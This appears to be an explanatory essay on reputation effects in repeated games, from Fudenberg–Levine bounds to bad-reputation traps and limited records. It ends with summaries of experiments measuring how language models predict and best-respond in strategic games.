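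The firm loses 2 each time a customer buys basic instead of premium, whatever the firm's quality. The guarantee is therefore the payoff from full trust minus 2(1 − δ) times the largest expected number of wrong responses. In the table below, the prior on each type is 0.01, and the entry is 1 wherever the formula gives less than 1.

| Type that the firm copies | Payoff once trusted | Expected wrong responses at most | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.9999 | δ = 0.999999 |
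|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality always | 2 | 6.6 | 1.87 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| High quality 2 times in 3 | 2.33 | 81 | 1 | 2.32 | 2.33 |
| High quality 51 times in 100 | 2.49 | about 23,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.44 |

A firm can therefore earn a payoff near 2.5 in principle, but only if it is extremely patient. As the mixture gets closer to even odds, the firm's payoff rises, but customers need longer to distinguish it from a mixture that would not deserve their trust.

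When customers were certain the firm was ordinary, no equilibrium gave it more than 2, because they bought premium only when the ordinary firm was willing to supply high quality. Customers who suspect the firm is a type committed to high quality may buy premium for that reason, even in a round when an ordinary firm would strictly prefer to cheat them.

The doubt changes the outcome more when customers see only the noisy reviews described earlier, which are right two times in three and limited the firm's payoff to 1. If customers believe there is a 0.01 probability that the firm always supplies high quality, an ordinary firm can copy that behavior and produce good reviews two times in three. A customer who gives high quality a probability of 1/2 expects good reviews half the time, so her error is again about 0.057 and the limit is again 81 wrong responses. At a δ of 0.999, the firm is guaranteed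 a payoff of about 1.84.

Mailath and Samuelson point out that noise slows reputation building, so the guaranteed payoff at any given δ is lower than with perfect monitoring. But they add that noise does even more damage to incentives based on rewards and punishments alone, so reputation brings a larger improvement.

### How often the firm supplies high quality

The 1989 theorem sets a lower bound on the firm's payoff, based on what the firm could earn by always supplying high quality. An ordinary firm may have an equilibrium plan that earns at least as much but treats its customers quite differently.

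Li and Pei's *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* examines what share of the time an ordinary long-run player plays the pure Stackelberg action in equilibrium. The paper assumes perfect monitoring and a single commitment type, which always plays that action. It weights rounds the same way as payoffs, so early rounds count for more. If the long-run player is patient, the share can be anything from a minimum F* up to 1.

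At the upper end, the ordinary firm supplies high quality in every round, as it does under grim trigger.

To find the minimum, Li and Pei look for the mixture of rounds with the least high quality that meets two conditions. The customers' purchases must be best responses in every round, and the firm must average at least the 2 that it could get by copying. High quality brings in premium sales most cheaply when the firm supplies it half the time, which is just enough for customers to buy premium and earns the firm 2.5. In the remaining rounds the firm can supply low quality to basic buyers and earn 1. If a fraction f of rounds are of the profitable kind, the firm averages

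2.5f + (1 − f) = 2, so f = 2/3

High quality occurs in half of those rounds, so F* is 1/3. The firm gets about 2 in both this equilibrium and the one with constant high quality. Customers average 3 when quality is always high and about 1.33 when it is high a third of the time.

In equilibria where the firm earns close to the minimum, it soon sells a low-quality product, which reveals that it is not committed. From then on, customers track its earnings and keep the average near 2, as they could have done if they had known its type from the start. The possibility of a committed firm still matters, because without it the firm might have earned as little as 1 in equilibrium.

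For product-choice games in general, the minimum is

F* = γ(1 − c) / (1 − γc)

where γ is the probability of high quality at which customers switch to premium, and c is the firm's cost of supplying high quality to a premium buyer as a share of what it gains from a premium sale. Both are 1/2 in the example. F* rises with γ, so customers who are harder to please get better treatment in the worst case. Li and Pei conclude that a government could raise the minimum by taxing the premium product or subsidizing the basic one.

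Suppose that every customer who buys premium pays a tax of 0.5. Customers then need a probability of 3/4 before premium is worth buying, and F* rises from 1/3 to 3/5. The tax raises customers' average payoff in the worst equilibrium from 1.33 to 1.6, even after they pay it, but lowers their payoff in the best equilibrium from 3 to 2.5.

Similar arithmetic applies to a version of the chain-store game in which the chain and its rival move at the same time. A small subsidy for entry makes rivals harder to deter, so the chain has to fight more often to keep them out. If the subsidy is so large that a rival gains from entry even when it is sure of a fight, fighting can't deter entry, so the chain stops fighting.

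We also can't infer much about the distant future from the guarantee of nearly 2. At a δ of 0.99, the rounds after the first 500 together carry less than 1 per cent of the weight in the firm's average, so the firm could treat every later customer badly and still earn close to 2 overall. When customers see only noisy reviews, its reputation does eventually disappear.

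## When reputations wear out, break off or do harm

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) study the same product-choice game, with reviews that are sometimes wrong. They prove that in every equilibrium an ordinary firm eventually loses its reputation for high quality, however patient it is and however strong its reputation once was.

### How a good name wears away

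Suppose that reviews are right two times in three, and that customers have become 99.9 per cent sure the firm is committed to high quality. An ordinary firm that now cheats a customer gains 1 immediately. A bad review at most halves the odds that the firm is committed, from 999 to 1 to about 500 to 1. Customers are then still 99.8 per cent sure, and the next one buys premium as before, so the firm has almost nothing to lose by cheating.

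If it cheated everyone, two reviews in three would halve the odds and the third would double them, so the odds would halve about once every three rounds. The firm could cheat for some 30 rounds before customers switched to basic. It might stop sooner to let its reputation recover, but it can't stop for good. Cripps and colleagues explain why, using equilibria in which play depends only on the firm's current reputation. If customers were sure that even an ordinary firm would supply high quality in some round, they would learn nothing about its type from that round's review. A bad review would then leave the firm's reputation unchanged, so an ordinary firm would cheat. In equilibrium, an ordinary firm must therefore supply low quality with some probability in every round. Customers then learn a little about the firm's type from each review, and in the long run they find out which type it is.

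The proof for all equilibria is similar. Customers' beliefs settle over time. If they settled on a positive probability that an ordinary firm was committed, customers would have stopped learning, which can happen only if they expect both types to behave alike. They would then keep buying premium regardless of the latest reviews. The firm would realize this and cheat, so the customers' expectation would be wrong.

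This argument depends on noise. When customers see the true quality, one low-quality product reveals that a firm is ordinary, and under grim trigger the firm can keep its reputation forever. But if the committed type randomizes, for example by supplying high quality three times in four, one low-quality product no longer reveals the firm's type, and the theorem applies again. So a reputation for such a mixture, which could earn the firm more than 2, is also temporary.

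The theorem is consistent with the high payoff that Fudenberg and Levine guarantee. They start from a given reputation and ask how patient the firm must be. Cripps and his co-authors hold the firm's patience fixed and let the game continue, so its reputation eventually becomes too small for that level of patience. With these reviews and a δ of 0.999, even a reputation of one in a million guarantees the firm a payoff of about 1.5, because it could rebuild its reputation. The guarantee falls to 1, which the firm can get without any reputation, when its reputation is about one in two trillion. By then, the remaining rounds count for very little in the average calculated at the start. Wolitzky points out that the firm isn't making a mistake, since it could have kept its payoff near 2 by always supplying high quality but does even better by cheating now and then.

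Once the reputation is gone, the firm and its customers can sustain only what repetition alone supports. If reviews are right two times in three, that means low quality and basic purchases. If reviews were right nine times in ten, rewards and punishments could still sustain some high quality, but this isn't guaranteed. Cripps and colleagues show that, under a technical condition, play in some equilibria almost certainly ends in low quality and basic purchases forever, even if it begins with a long stretch of high quality and premium purchases. A customer in that early stretch gets close to 3 and a late one gets 1, so short-run players may care a good deal about when they play, as the researchers observe.

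### What keeps a reputation alive

Some restaurants have kept good reputations for decades, so the model must leave something out. Cripps and colleagues suggest that when a reputation lasts, something keeps renewing the uncertainty about the long-run player's type.

A change of owner could do this. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) assumes a small chance each round that the firm's type is replaced by a new one, drawn from the original probabilities. A firm with a ruined name can then behave well and hope that customers will attribute the improvement to new management. As Wolitzky explains, the firm's expected payoff from any point in the game is at least what it would be at the start if its reputation were the original one multiplied by the chance of a change. If customers initially put the chance of a committed firm at 1 per cent, and the type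 changes with probability 1 in 10,000 per round, that product is one in a million. With the noisy reviews and a δ of 0.999, the firm is then guaranteed about 1.5 at every point in the game.

Changes in a firm's type can also give a competent firm a reason to keep working hard. Wolitzky's *Lecture 10* (2024) presents a 2001 model by Mailath and Samuelson in which customers worry that the firm is inept and can never make an effort. If the firm's type never changes, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium in which a competent firm makes an effort. After enough good results, its reputation would be so secure that it could stop trying, and customers who foresee this won't pay extra for a good reputation. If the type changes every round, customers can't learn about the current firm from past results, so the firm again has no reason to make an effort. Between these extremes, constant effort is an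 equilibrium if its cost is low enough, because customers are never certain of the firm's type and a bad result always damages its reputation.

A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on the kind of news its customers receive. In *Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009), a firm's quality depends on its past investment. If customers learn from occasional successes, the firm invests while its reputation is low and stops once it is high. If they learn from failures, a firm with a high reputation has the most to lose. Wolitzky notes that in the extreme case, where any failure proves that quality is low, a firm that fails may stop investing permanently.

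### Short records and cycles of trust

A reputation can also recover if customers see only the long-run player's actions in the last few rounds, the case Liu and Skrzypacz study in *Limited Records and Reputation*. *Essays on Reputation and Repeated Games* (Sperisen, 2015) mentions the real example of the Better Business Bureau, an American organization that reports complaints about a business from the last 36 months but not how much business it did.

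In their model, each customer chooses how far to trust the firm, for instance through the size of her order, and the firm gains more from exploiting a larger order. One example of the equilibrium has a very patient firm that earns the size of the order when it is honest and twice as much when it exploits the customer. Customers see the last three rounds.

| Honest rounds since the firm last exploited a customer | Size of order | Firm's average payoff if it always exploits at this point |
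|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 16 |
| 1 | 12 | (8 + 24)/2 = 16 |
| 2 | 14 | (8 + 12 + 28)/3 = 16 |
| 3 or more | 15 | (8 + 12 + 14 + 30)/4 = 16 |

Orders grow just fast enough to make the firm indifferent between exploiting now and waiting another round. Once three honest rounds have cleared the firm's record, orders stop growing. Staying honest would then earn it 15 a round, so it exploits the next customer and the cycle starts again.

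The customers in the first three rows can see that the firm has recently exploited someone, so they know it is not committed to honesty. They still place orders because they expect it to be honest often enough while it restores its record. The customer who sees a clean record cannot tell whether the firm is committed or ordinary. She places the largest order, and an ordinary firm always exploits her.

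Unlike the reputation built on noisy reviews, the cycle never goes into a final decline. Liu and Skrzypacz find that the lower bound on the firm's payoff holds at every point in the game, not only at the start, so a customer in round 10,000 has much the same prospects as one in round 100.

### The honest mechanic nobody hires

In all these models the long-run player benefits from a good reputation while it lasts. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which the wish to look good destroys the whole value of the relationship.

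The long-run player is a car mechanic. Each motorist's car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong one −2, and going elsewhere 0. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist. Motorists think there is a 1 per cent chance that the mechanic is dishonest and replaces every engine. They see his past repairs but not what the cars needed.

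In a single round, the motorist hires the mechanic, an honest mechanic does the right repair, and the motorist's expected payoff is 0.985. When the game is repeated, motorists judge the mechanic by his record. An honest mechanic replaces half the engines and a dishonest one replaces them all, so each replacement doubles the odds that he is dishonest. The probability that he is dishonest is 0.56 after seven replacements in a row and 0.72 after eight. Motorists stop hiring him when it passes 2/3, so an eighth replacement in a row would end his business. The chance that an honest mechanic's first eight cars all need new engines is only 1 in 256.

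Now suppose that an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and the next car also needs a new one. If he does a tune-up instead, he proves that he is honest, since a dishonest mechanic never does one. Assume that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest. His two options are then worth

new engine: (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0 = 1 − δ

tune-up: (1 − δ) × (−2) + δ × 1 = 3δ − 2

The tune-up is worth more when δ is above 3/4, so a patient mechanic will do one at this point whatever the car needs. A tune-up is wrong half the time, so hiring him is worth (1 − 2)/2, or −0.5, to the motorist even if she is sure he is honest. Hiring him is also worth −0.5 to her if he is dishonest. She can work this out, so she goes elsewhere.

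So seven replacements are enough to end his business. After six, he faces the same choice and again does a tune-up whatever the car needs, so motorists stay away after six as well. The same argument applies at each earlier step, back to the first motorist, who doesn't hire him either. An honest mechanic and all his potential customers get 0, even though there was only a 1 per cent chance that he was dishonest. A less patient mechanic, with a δ below 3/4, would have done the right repairs and stayed in business at least for a while.

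Without the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, they sometimes hire the mechanic in some equilibria. Wolitzky reports that the mechanic's and the motorists' payoffs still go to zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

Unlike the firm in the product-choice game, the mechanic can't win motorists over by being honest for long enough, because when a motorist stays away, there is no repair for others to observe. The losses also depend on motorists being short-sighted. A motorist who expects many future repairs might risk a bad one to learn whether the mechanic is honest, but a short-run motorist won't take that risk for information that benefits only later customers. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives.

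Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, find the same problem in a wider class of games, including advice from doctors and stockbrokers. For the problem to arise, the short-run players must be able to stay away, staying away must be the worst they can do to the long-run player, and every action that would attract them must carry some risk of looking bad. The mechanic faces this risk because good service sometimes requires a new engine. Telling motorists how earlier repairs turned out doesn't solve the problem unless the information is perfectly accurate. The problem would disappear if they could see everything he does and also what he would have done for a car in the other condition.

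One remedy is for the mechanic to give customers a gift large enough to make hiring him worthwhile even when he does the same repair on every car. A dishonest mechanic in the model never gives anything away, so the gift proves honesty without harming the customer. A small gift doesn't help, because motorists still won't come.

Motorists might also suspect that he is committed to doing the right repair every time. With these payoffs, they would hire him if they put a probability of more than 1/3 on that type, whatever they believed about the other types. But Ely and colleagues show that when both committed types are very unlikely, the honest type has to be many times more likely than the dishonest one to prevent the collapse, and the required ratio grows without limit as the two probabilities shrink.

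### When motorists know less

If a long record causes the trouble, a shorter one might help. Sperisen studies motorists who see only the last T rounds, including whether anyone hired the mechanic. With the payoffs above and a 1 per cent doubt, his formulas imply that for T of 7 or less there is an equilibrium in which an honest mechanic does the right repair every time and motorists always hire him, because they can never see enough replacements to stop hiring him. For T of 120 or more, the market collapses again if the mechanic is patient enough. The outcome for T between 8 and 119 is unclear.

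A record of 120 rounds has the same effect as an endless one because motorists also learn from one another's decisions. If some avoid the mechanic because of his early repairs, those who come later and can't see the repairs still see that nobody hired him, and they stay away too. Sperisen calls this an echo. In Liu and Skrzypacz's model, customers see only the firm's own actions, so the firm can clear its record by behaving well for a few rounds. The mechanic can't do the same because nobody is hiring him.

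Short records keep the market from collapsing, but motorists then hire a dishonest mechanic as readily as an honest one. Word of mouth can do better. Sperisen supposes that a motorist hears about the previous round with probability λ, about the one before that with probability λ², and so on. If λ is 1/3, an average of half a later customer hears about each customer's experience. When λ is 1/3 or less, an honest mechanic does the right repair in every equilibrium, because too few people will hear about it for him to gain from doing a bad repair to protect his reputation. Some motorists happen to hear of enough replacements to avoid a dishonest mechanic, so later motorists do better on average than if they knew nothing. When λ is close to 1, the market collapses again.

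Weak word of mouth also removes the long-run player's benefits from a reputation. In the chain-store game, Sperisen finds that if memories fade fast enough, an ordinary chain accommodates every rival, as it would with no reputation to protect. Rivals gain from this, and those that hear of a past fight can still avoid a chain that really is tough.

### When the game can end early

In the product-choice game, at most six customers buy basic from a firm that always supplies high quality, and a patient firm can put up with six bad rounds if it survives them. But if each basic purchase has a 50 per cent chance of bankrupting the firm, its chance of surviving six is 1 in 64, so it will probably fail before customers learn to trust it. Greater patience doesn't help, because the good rounds that would outweigh the bad ones may never come.

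*Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2025) studies games in which the players' actions affect the probability that play ends permanently. For example, a firm may close after too many poor products, or a central bank may fall to a currency attack. Even if everyone sees all of the long-run player's actions, some equilibria can give it an arbitrarily low payoff. In these equilibria, an ordinary long-run player probably leaves the game in the first round, because the short-run players' later actions would give it too little reason to copy the committed type.

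Luo finds two conditions that together restore the Stackelberg payoff. First, the game must be likely enough to continue that some equilibrium could sustain the Stackelberg action. Second, short-run players must act the same way whenever they hold the same beliefs about the long-run player's type. Under these conditions, the long-run player plays the Stackelberg action in every round.

In the chain-store game, for example, the chain might lose its whole business if it accommodates a rival. The chain gets its full Stackelberg payoff if the second condition holds, but otherwise there may be equilibria in which it gets no more than its minmax payoff. The result is therefore weaker than the 1989 theorem, which needed no such condition.

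### When the short-run players can choose a replacement

In Luo's model the relationship ends when the game does, but voters who dismiss a politician get another one. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models short-sighted voters who arrive one per round, look at the incumbent's past results and decide whether to keep him. Good politicians always make an effort, while opportunists want to stay in office but would rather not work. The results are only a noisy sign of effort.

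When effort is not much of a burden, results are informative and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists work in every round. In other equilibria, some officeholders never stop shirking occasionally, and voters sometimes replace a politician whose reputation is better than a newcomer's. For example, suppose that half of all newcomers are good and that a new opportunist would work with probability 0.8. A newcomer then works with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. An incumbent who is good with probability 0.7, and who would certainly shirk if he were an opportunist, works with probability only 0.7, so a voter who cares only about this round replaces him. If politicians expect this, a good reputation does less to protect their jobs, and they have less reason to build one.

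When conditions are too poor for opportunists to work in every round, the long-run outcome is better. Kartik and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, voters eventually dismiss every opportunist who takes office and find a good politician whom they keep forever. An opportunist can't pass for a good politician indefinitely, so voters become nearly certain that he is an opportunist and prefer to try someone new. A good politician may also lose office after a run of bad luck, but each one has some chance of building a reputation strong enough to stay.

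Later voters do best here, whereas later customers did worst in the case with noisy reviews and a single firm, where customers who learned the firm's type had no other firm to choose. When good politicians are scarce, early voters mostly get newcomers who shirk, and the resulting evidence helps later voters choose.

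## Why an accurate model of the opponent does not protect a myopic player

The short-run players in these theorems already predict their patient opponent well, but they have no reason to act on what a prediction implies for later rounds. Learning to predict the opponent better would therefore not keep them from doing badly against it.

### How rarely customers are fooled

The limit on customers' total error, which showed how quickly a firm can win their trust, also shows how rarely a firm can deceive them. Suppose again that customers give probability 0.01 to the firm being committed to high quality and 0.99 to it being ordinary, and that it is ordinary. In equilibrium they know what an ordinary firm would do after every history, but they aren't sure they are facing one. Their total expected error in predicting this firm over the whole game is therefore at most −log 0.99, or about 0.01.

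Here, a firm fools a customer if it is certain to supply low quality when she thinks high quality is at least as likely as low. If customers see the quality of every past product, each fooled customer again adds at least 0.69 to the total error. The expected number of fooled customers is then at most 0.01/0.69, or about 0.015, however long the game lasts. With reviews that are right only two times in three, the limit is about 0.18.

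In the earlier example, an ordinary firm could cheat about 30 customers in a row, but only because customers were 99.9 per cent sure that it was committed. If customers start out believing there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is committed, an ordinary firm has less than one chance in 98,000 of winning that much trust.

### A refusal that never pays

A customer who knows that the firm supplies high quality 51 per cent of the time values premium at 1.53 and basic at 1.51, so she buys premium. The firm chose 51 per cent because it knows she will accept it. If customers refused to buy premium when the rate was below 75 per cent, the firm would do best to supply high quality 75 per cent of the time, and each customer would get 2.25.

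Refusing costs her 0.02 now. If one refusal were enough to change the firm's policy, it would bring 0.72 in every later round. In general, a refusal that costs c now and brings g in every later round is worthwhile when

δ × g > (1 − δ) × c

where δ is the customer's own discount factor. With these numbers, the refusal pays for anyone with a δ above 0.027, which is still extremely impatient. When δ is 0, the left side is zero however large g is. A better model of the firm would give the customer a better estimate of g, but she gives it no weight. For a customer who buys only once, g may be large, but it goes to other people.

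The first rival in the chain-store game is in a similar position. It can understand exactly why an ordinary chain would fight, but that doesn't make a fight less likely. Even private proof that the chain was ordinary wouldn't help a rival in any of the first 17 towns, because later rivals wouldn't have that proof. The chain would still fight with a probability of at least 7/9, so the rival would expect to lose by entering. Private proof could change a rival's decision only in the last two towns.

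### Three meanings of "exploited"

Whether the patient player exploits the short-sighted one depends on what we compare the outcome with.

One possible standard for protection is the minmax payoff. A player who predicts correctly and best-responds can't get less than this, which is also why no equilibrium gave the long-run player less than its minmax payoff. In the product-choice game, this guarantees the customer at least 1. The guarantee applies to her average payoff, because she still earns 0 if she buys the premium product and it happens to be low quality. It also depends on her predicting correctly, since a customer who wrongly expects high quality gets 0 every time.

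Another standard is what a patient player would get in the same position. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) makes this comparison easy with an example it credits to Wei Dai. A customer visits a shop on two days and wants one unit of a product each day. A unit is worth the same to him on both days, and the shop thinks this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The shop remembers whether he bought on the first day.

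A far-sighted customer knows that buying today will raise tomorrow's price. In equilibrium, the shop charges 0.3 on the first day, and he buys only if the product is worth at least 0.6 to him. The shop then charges 0.6 on the second day if he bought and 0.3 if he didn't. A short-sighted customer buys whenever the price is below his value, so the shop can learn more from each purchase. The shop earns the most by charging 0.57 on the first day, then repeating that price if he buys and halving it if he doesn't.

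| | Shop's average revenue | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted customer, shop remembers | 0.45 | 0.325 |
| Either customer, shop forgets | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Short-sighted customer, shop remembers | 0.57 | 0.22 |

The short-sighted customer may know the shop's pricing rule perfectly. If the product is worth 0.6 to him, he gains 0.03 by buying today and another 0.03 tomorrow. If he refused today, he would gain 0.31 tomorrow. He buys anyway because he considers only today's gain, which is 0.03 if he buys and nothing if he refuses.

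Patience doesn't always help the weaker side. In the product-choice game, a patient firm can exploit a patient customer with threats that a short-sighted customer would ignore.

To judge whether the long-run player makes short-run players worse off, the fair comparison is with an opponent who has the same payoffs but no future payoffs to protect. By this standard, the customers gain from facing a patient firm. A firm with no future supplies low quality, which gives customers a payoff of 1, whereas a patient firm with a reputation to build gives them an average of between 1.33 and 3.

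The 20 rivals would earn 0.5 each, or 10 in total, against a chain that accommodates everyone. When they put a probability of 1/10 on the chain being tough, they lose most of that, because the first 17 earn nothing and the last three can expect about 0.8 between them.

The two games differ in whether the short-run player's single-round payoff exceeds its minmax payoff. In the product-choice game, both payoffs are 1, so a correct prediction protects the customer from getting less than she would in a single round. In the chain-store game, the rival gets 0.5 in a single round, but its minmax payoff is 0, which it gets by staying out, so a patient opponent can reduce its payoff from 0.5 to 0.

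### When early choices change later ones

The minmax guarantee applies to one round at a time, and the models assume that every round offers the same choices. In practice, a purchase can change which choices are available later.

Suppose a workshop is the only customer of a local supplier. Each week it buys one part, which is worth 10 to it, at a price of 6. A larger supplier offers the part for 5. After four weeks without a sale, the local supplier closes and the larger one raises its price to 9.50. If the workshop always takes the better offer, it gains 5 a week for four weeks and 0.50 a week after that. Its total gain over a year is 44, compared with 208 if it had stayed with the local supplier.

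Every purchase was a best response to that week's prices, and the workshop could have known the whole plan in advance. While the local supplier was open, the workshop was guaranteed a gain of at least 4 a week. The guarantee still holds after the closure, but it is now only 0 because of the workshop's own purchases.

### When a better model helps

Better information is useful to a short-sighted player when it changes which action is best now. If the customer could inspect the product before choosing, she would buy premium when quality was high and basic when it was low. The firm would then earn 2 from high quality and 1 from low, so even a firm with no future sales would supply high quality, and the customer would get 3. Knowing the firm's exact odds of supplying high quality helped her much less, because the firm could still ship low quality to a premium buyer.

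Catching lies helps for the same reason. *Bayesian persuasion* is the study of how a sender chooses what to reveal to a receiver, and *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026) covers senders who worry that the receiver will check their reports. In a special case from Ederer and Min (2022), the receiver learns the truth with a fixed probability. Suppose the firm always claims high quality but supplies it only 40 per cent of the time. A customer who can't check buys basic and gets 1.4 on average. If a check reveals the true quality three times in four, she buys premium only when it shows high quality, and her average rises to 1.7.

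Learning that a supposedly tough chain is ordinary can also help entrants, provided everyone learns it. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds a public signal about the chain's type to the chain-store game. The signal arrives after every round, whether or not there was a fight. These signals gradually erode an ordinary chain's reputation even if nobody enters, much as noisy reviews eroded the firm's. A fight can restore the chain's reputation, but later signals erode it again, so the chain has less reason to fight.

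Without public news, a patient enough chain deters nearly every rival in a long game, however much a fight costs. Dilmé and Kolb find that with news, deterrence still becomes complete as the game gets longer if a fight costs less than some threshold, but not if it costs more. The threshold stays finite however patient the chain is, so public news keeps some markets open if fights are expensive enough. Dilmé and Kolb also warn that a signal more informative by the usual statistical standards doesn't always weaken deterrence more.

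Private proof did not help the early rivals because later rivals had not seen it, so the chain had the same reason to fight as before. Public news reaches the later rivals too, which changes what the chain can gain by fighting.

### When knowing less helps

If the chain fights because other rivals are watching, the rivals might do better if none of them could watch. Schlegel and Sun study players who can commit to forgetting. They regard this as a thought experiment for people but a realistic option for AI agents, which can run on secure hardware that deletes what they have learned and provides others with proof of the deletion.

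Schlegel and Sun give an example in which a buyer and a seller haggle over a carpet worth $12,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller asks for $10,000 and the buyer offers $4,000. Each suspects the other may be too stubborn ever to give in, so both waste time holding out to look stubborn. Suppose the buyer can visibly make himself forget how long the haggling has lasted. He can no longer gradually become convinced that the seller is stubborn, so he never reaches the point of giving in. Schlegel and Sun describe an equilibrium in which the seller sees this and accepts $4,000.

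Here one player gains by forgetting alone, because the seller's stubbornness is aimed at him. Their next example is closer to the chain-store game. A mafia extorts a different business each day, and the owner offers either a high or a low payment. Owners fear that the mafia may be reckless and kill anyone who offers too little. A mafia that isn't reckless kills too, to keep that fear alive, so every owner pays the high amount. An owner who forgets the earlier killings gains nothing, since the mafia would still kill him to frighten the next one. But if all the owners visibly give up their knowledge of the record, killing no longer frightens anyone. The mafia then accepts low payments, and the owners offer them. (This presumably requires the chance of a truly reckless mafia to be small enough for owners to risk it.)

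The same step would protect the rivals in the chain-store game. If none of them could see what happened in other towns, an ordinary chain would accommodate every entrant. Every rival would then enter, with an expected payoff of 0.4 after allowing for the 1/10 chance that the chain is tough. Their total expected payoff would rise from 0.8 to 8.

Customers in the product-choice game would be worse off if they forgot the firm's past behavior. With no record to protect, the firm would supply low quality, and the customers' payoff would fall back to 1.

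Customers can benefit from a record of a seller's past effort, but a longer record can protect them less. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (Pei, 2022) studies customers who see how many times a seller made a high or low effort in the last K rounds, but not in what order, and who don't know how long the game has lasted. In the games it considers, where effort costs the seller less when customers trust the seller, a patient seller does well for any K. Customers are guaranteed nearly their best possible payoff only if K is below some cutoff.

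This is because customers with accurate beliefs forgive too easily. Suppose that K is 10 and the seller makes a low effort once every ten rounds. A customer who sees one low effort in the record knows that the seller isn't committed to high effort. But she also correctly infers that the chance of a low effort this time is only about one in ten, so she trusts the seller. Every other customer reasons the same way, so the seller never loses trust for its lapses. With a shorter record, fewer customers see each lapse, but one low effort makes another look more likely, so the customers who see it withdraw their trust and the seller has a reason to avoid the lapse.

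### Language models that look one move ahead

The customers in these models reason perfectly. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies AI agents that predict an opponent's next move and then choose the best reply.

The proof starts from a standard result about Bayesian learning. If each agent's initial beliefs don't rule out anything that can actually happen in the game, its forecasts of the next move become accurate. Once every agent has an accurate forecast and best-responds to it, their moves are by definition a Nash equilibrium of the single round. Kang proves this for agents that reply to the one move they consider most likely. He also proves an approximate version for agents that pick a hypothesis about the opponent at random, in proportion to how likely they think it is, and reply to the move it predicts. This version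 also assumes that evidence eventually rules out any wrong hypothesis that would change the agent's choice.

Agents of this kind therefore converge, but they can't converge to an outcome where one of them gives up something now to gain in later rounds. Kang shows that agents can converge to equilibria of the whole repeated game if they infer the opponent's full strategy and plan against it.

He tests this with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. Two copies play each other for at least 200 rounds, and each combination of game and method is repeated 20 times. In the first method, the model chooses a move directly, with its reasoning switched off. In the second, it predicts the opponent's next move and then chooses its own. In the third, it picks the opponent's likely strategy from a list, and a program simulates how different replies would do over many rounds.

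The five games are the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game in which the players prefer different outcomes, a game between two firms running promotions, one between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and one between a seller and a buyer who can't judge quality. Kang measures how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matches any equilibrium, and how often it matches a particular cooperative plan. For the second measure, Kang describes the plan in the prompt and tells the model to expect its opponent to follow it.

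| Method | Any equilibrium | Cooperative plan | Cooperative plan, payoffs unknown at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 100% in four games, 0% in the seller–buyer game | 0% in all five | 0–10% |
| Predict the next move, then choose | 100% in all five | 0% in all five | 0–15% |
| Infer the strategy, then plan | 100% in all five | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperative plan gives each player a payoff of 3 per round, and mutual cheating gives each 0. The agents that looked one move ahead never cooperated in the final rounds, although they had been prompted to expect cooperation. Expecting cooperation gives such an agent a reason to cheat, because cheating a cooperator has a payoff of 5.

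The coordination game doesn't fit this explanation. Every cooperative path that Kang lists for it consists of single-round equilibria, so a short-sighted player with accurate predictions would have no reason to leave the path. The 0 per cent there must reflect a failure to coordinate on the plan. Also, the lookahead in the third method comes more from the simulations than from the model itself, so the experiment compares decision procedures and doesn't measure how far ahead Qwen looks on its own.

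The experiment also never pairs a planner with a short-sighted opponent, because both copies always use the same method. In the seller–buyer game, only the seller has to resist temptation. It earns 3 from a willing buyer if it provides high quality and 4 if it provides low quality. The buyer's best response to high quality is to buy, so she needs no patience. A planning seller could in principle sustain high quality with a buyer who looks only one move ahead, as the firm does in the product-choice game.

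### Models that predict well and choose badly

The minmax guarantee requires a player to both predict correctly and choose the best response. Language models may fail at the second step. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) compare what models appear to know about an opponent with what they do.

In one experiment, a model plays a game with two actions per player and random payoffs against an opponent that chooses its actions with fixed probabilities. The model sees the payoffs and past moves but has to estimate the probabilities. Just before the model chooses, the researchers use a linear predictor trained on other games to read an estimate of the opponent's strategy from the model's internal activity. They compare the model's play with the best response to that estimate.

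Llama 3.1 70B's own play covers only 34.4 per cent of the distance between random choice and the best possible play, even though the information needed to play well is in the model when it chooses. Best-responding to the decoded estimate would capture 96.2 per cent of the remaining improvement, bringing the total to about 97.5 per cent.

Sobotka and colleagues also report that in about 95 per cent of games, across three open-weight models, playing the best response would have raised the model's payoff. This is less dramatic than it sounds, because a model that gives even a small probability to the worse action earns slightly less than the best response would. The payoff comparison is stronger evidence, and the researchers reach the same conclusion when they count only the model's most likely action.

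Part of the problem is that Llama is biased towards certain labels. It often chooses the best response with a probability above 0.9 when that response is called A, but the probability is much lower and varies widely when it is called B. A bias like this can push a player below its minmax payoff even if it predicts perfectly. A customer who knows that low quality is coming but still buys premium 30 per cent of the time gets 0.7 instead of 1. An opponent that knew about the bias could exploit it in a single round, without needing to be patient.

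The gap is smaller in stronger models. GPT-5.4 mini's choices in two-action games are nearly consistent with its stated beliefs, and best-responding to those beliefs would improve its payoff in only 8.5 per cent of trials. With a third action, the figure rises to 28.1 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reason in writing before they answer, mostly lose the preference for particular labels.

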